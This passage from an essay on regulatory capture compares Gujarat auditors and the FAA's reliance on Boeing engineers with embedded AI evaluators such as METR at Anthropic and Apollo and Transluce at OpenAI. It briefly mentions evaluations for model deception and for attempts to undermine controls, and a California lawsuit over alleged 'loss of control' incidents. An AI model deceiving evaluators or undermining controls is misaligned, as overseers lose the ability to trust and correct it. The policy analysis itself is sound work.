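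The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on their incentives. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together. A government that adopted only central payment might see much less improvement.

The experiment also shows a weakness in pass marks. When a limit is clear, a tester who depends on the company knows exactly what result to report. A regulator can check its files for signs of this. If the limit is 100, and 40 companies report readings between 95 and 99 but only three report readings between 101 and 105, the testers have probably adjusted some of the readings or repeated the test until the company passed.

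### The 737 MAX

Downer's 2009 study described how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on manufacturers' engineers. By the time it developed the 737 MAX, Boeing was selecting the engineers who acted for the FAA, and they answered to Boeing's managers. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

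Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA group that decides what training pilots need did not know about this extension and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

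A company can also lie to a distant regulator, so the deception alone does not show that the FAA was too close to Boeing. But the FAA had fewer ways to notice the deception because much of the detailed knowledge of the aircraft was inside Boeing. A congressional investigation published in 2020 also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

One disaster cannot show how often delegation fails, and airliners became very safe over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers. Part of what had changed before the disaster was who picked those engineers. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf. This addressed one of the weaknesses that random assignment addressed in Gujarat.

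### Outside evaluators move in at Anthropic

Before there was much AI regulation, people already worried about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts talked most about companies setting the agenda, and also mentioned lobbying, money for academic research and control over information. They mainly described influence on legislators and public debate, so we can learn little from the interviews about officials who examine a company's models every week.

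The closest equivalents to such officials appeared in late 2026, but they work for private organizations. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in the largest banks.

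METR's evaluators at Anthropic have company laptops and office space, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

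Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Its criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions.

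An earlier METR project at Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October, gave the company broader redaction rights, allowing it to remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them relied on redacted evidence.

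Some of those conclusions were inconvenient for Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

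METR, a private evaluator with close access, publicly contradicted its host a few weeks before the host planned to sell shares. But because of redactions, readers had to take much of METR's work on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other companies how to speed up.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. No settled methods exist yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. If METR publishes a conclusion without the data, other researchers cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion, and the next regulator who wants to set a pass mark will have little to base it on.

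### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Their projects are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior, and says that Transluce did not have employee-level access.

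Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI refused it.

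Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one condition of the pilot is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

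Under Apollo's terms, an OpenAI engineer can still speak privately to an evaluator, as the mine safety managers Braithwaite described did with inspectors, and the tip may tell Apollo where to look. But if the engineer's word is the only evidence, Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement to make it public. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, criticized the new terms for making it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

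The most direct evidence that a relationship affected what evaluators wrote comes from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that the two organizations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had been aware of the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report.

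Evaluators may soften their criticism of a company to keep their access to it, though few would admit this. They can do so without being dishonest or liking the company. A harsh sentence in one report could lead the company to refuse access after the next accident, and an evaluator who cares about safety has good reason to weigh the criticism against that risk.

| | Gujarat auditors before the reform | Gujarat auditors under the reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
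|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Donors | Not OpenAI, except for computing and workspace |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; a board committee gets everything |
| What a bad finding can lead to | A penalty | A penalty | Publicity | Publicity, or action by the company's board |

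### Money and the choice of evaluator

METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments. So it does not need Anthropic's money in the way the Gujarat auditors needed the plants' fees, but it does need Anthropic's permission, which the company can withdraw.

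SE Gyges (2026) considers this fatal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and adds that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself has disclosed. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That standard is hard to meet in a small field, since many of the people able to judge an advanced model have worked, studied or lived with someone who builds one. An AI regulator that hires them will have the same problem, even if a government pays their salaries.

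A regulator with legal powers like the AI Office's does not depend on an invitation, so its officials can write a blunt report without risking their access, at least legally. Testing institutes are closer to METR's position, as Britain found when it lost early access to some models in September 2026. Resident bank examiners are therefore more comparable to a regulator than to METR, but the study of American banks suggests that even examiners with legal powers can be too lenient.

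A regulator can also more easily charge a company without letting it choose its reviewer. The European Medicines Agency charges drug companies for its advice, but a company cannot take its application to a cheaper or more lenient agency. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers for evaluations, pay the evaluators itself and assign them at random from a list of qualified firms. Random assignment would be less useful if only a handful of firms qualified, because each developer would soon have worked with all of them.

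### Rotation, and what a finding can lead to

Rotation has a drawback, since the aviation officials Downer describes needed years to learn which engineers were careful. One compromise is for two agencies to take turns, as they do with the American banks, while each keeps its own experienced staff. If one agency regularly sees problems that the other misses, somebody can ask why. A regulator could also move its evaluators between developers, so that they keep their technical knowledge and can compare companies. An evaluator who has seen only one developer's safeguards has less idea whether they are unusually weak. AI companies may resist such moves. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets.

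Publication lets other people notice when an evaluator has been too lenient, though it cannot make the evaluator independent. Where secrecy is justified, a regulator can review the unpublished evidence. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, or ask OpenAI for the version that goes to its board's committee, and then tell the public whether that evidence supports the published conclusion. If regulators did this routinely, developers might want to give evaluators less, so it would work best where the law already requires the underlying information.

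Sanctions also matter, because honest findings change little if nobody acts on them. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to cooperate with evaluators, whose good opinion could help it in court, and a reason to be careful about what those evaluators publish. A regulator that expects candor in its regular meetings could promise to treat a company that discloses a problem early more leniently than one that hides it.
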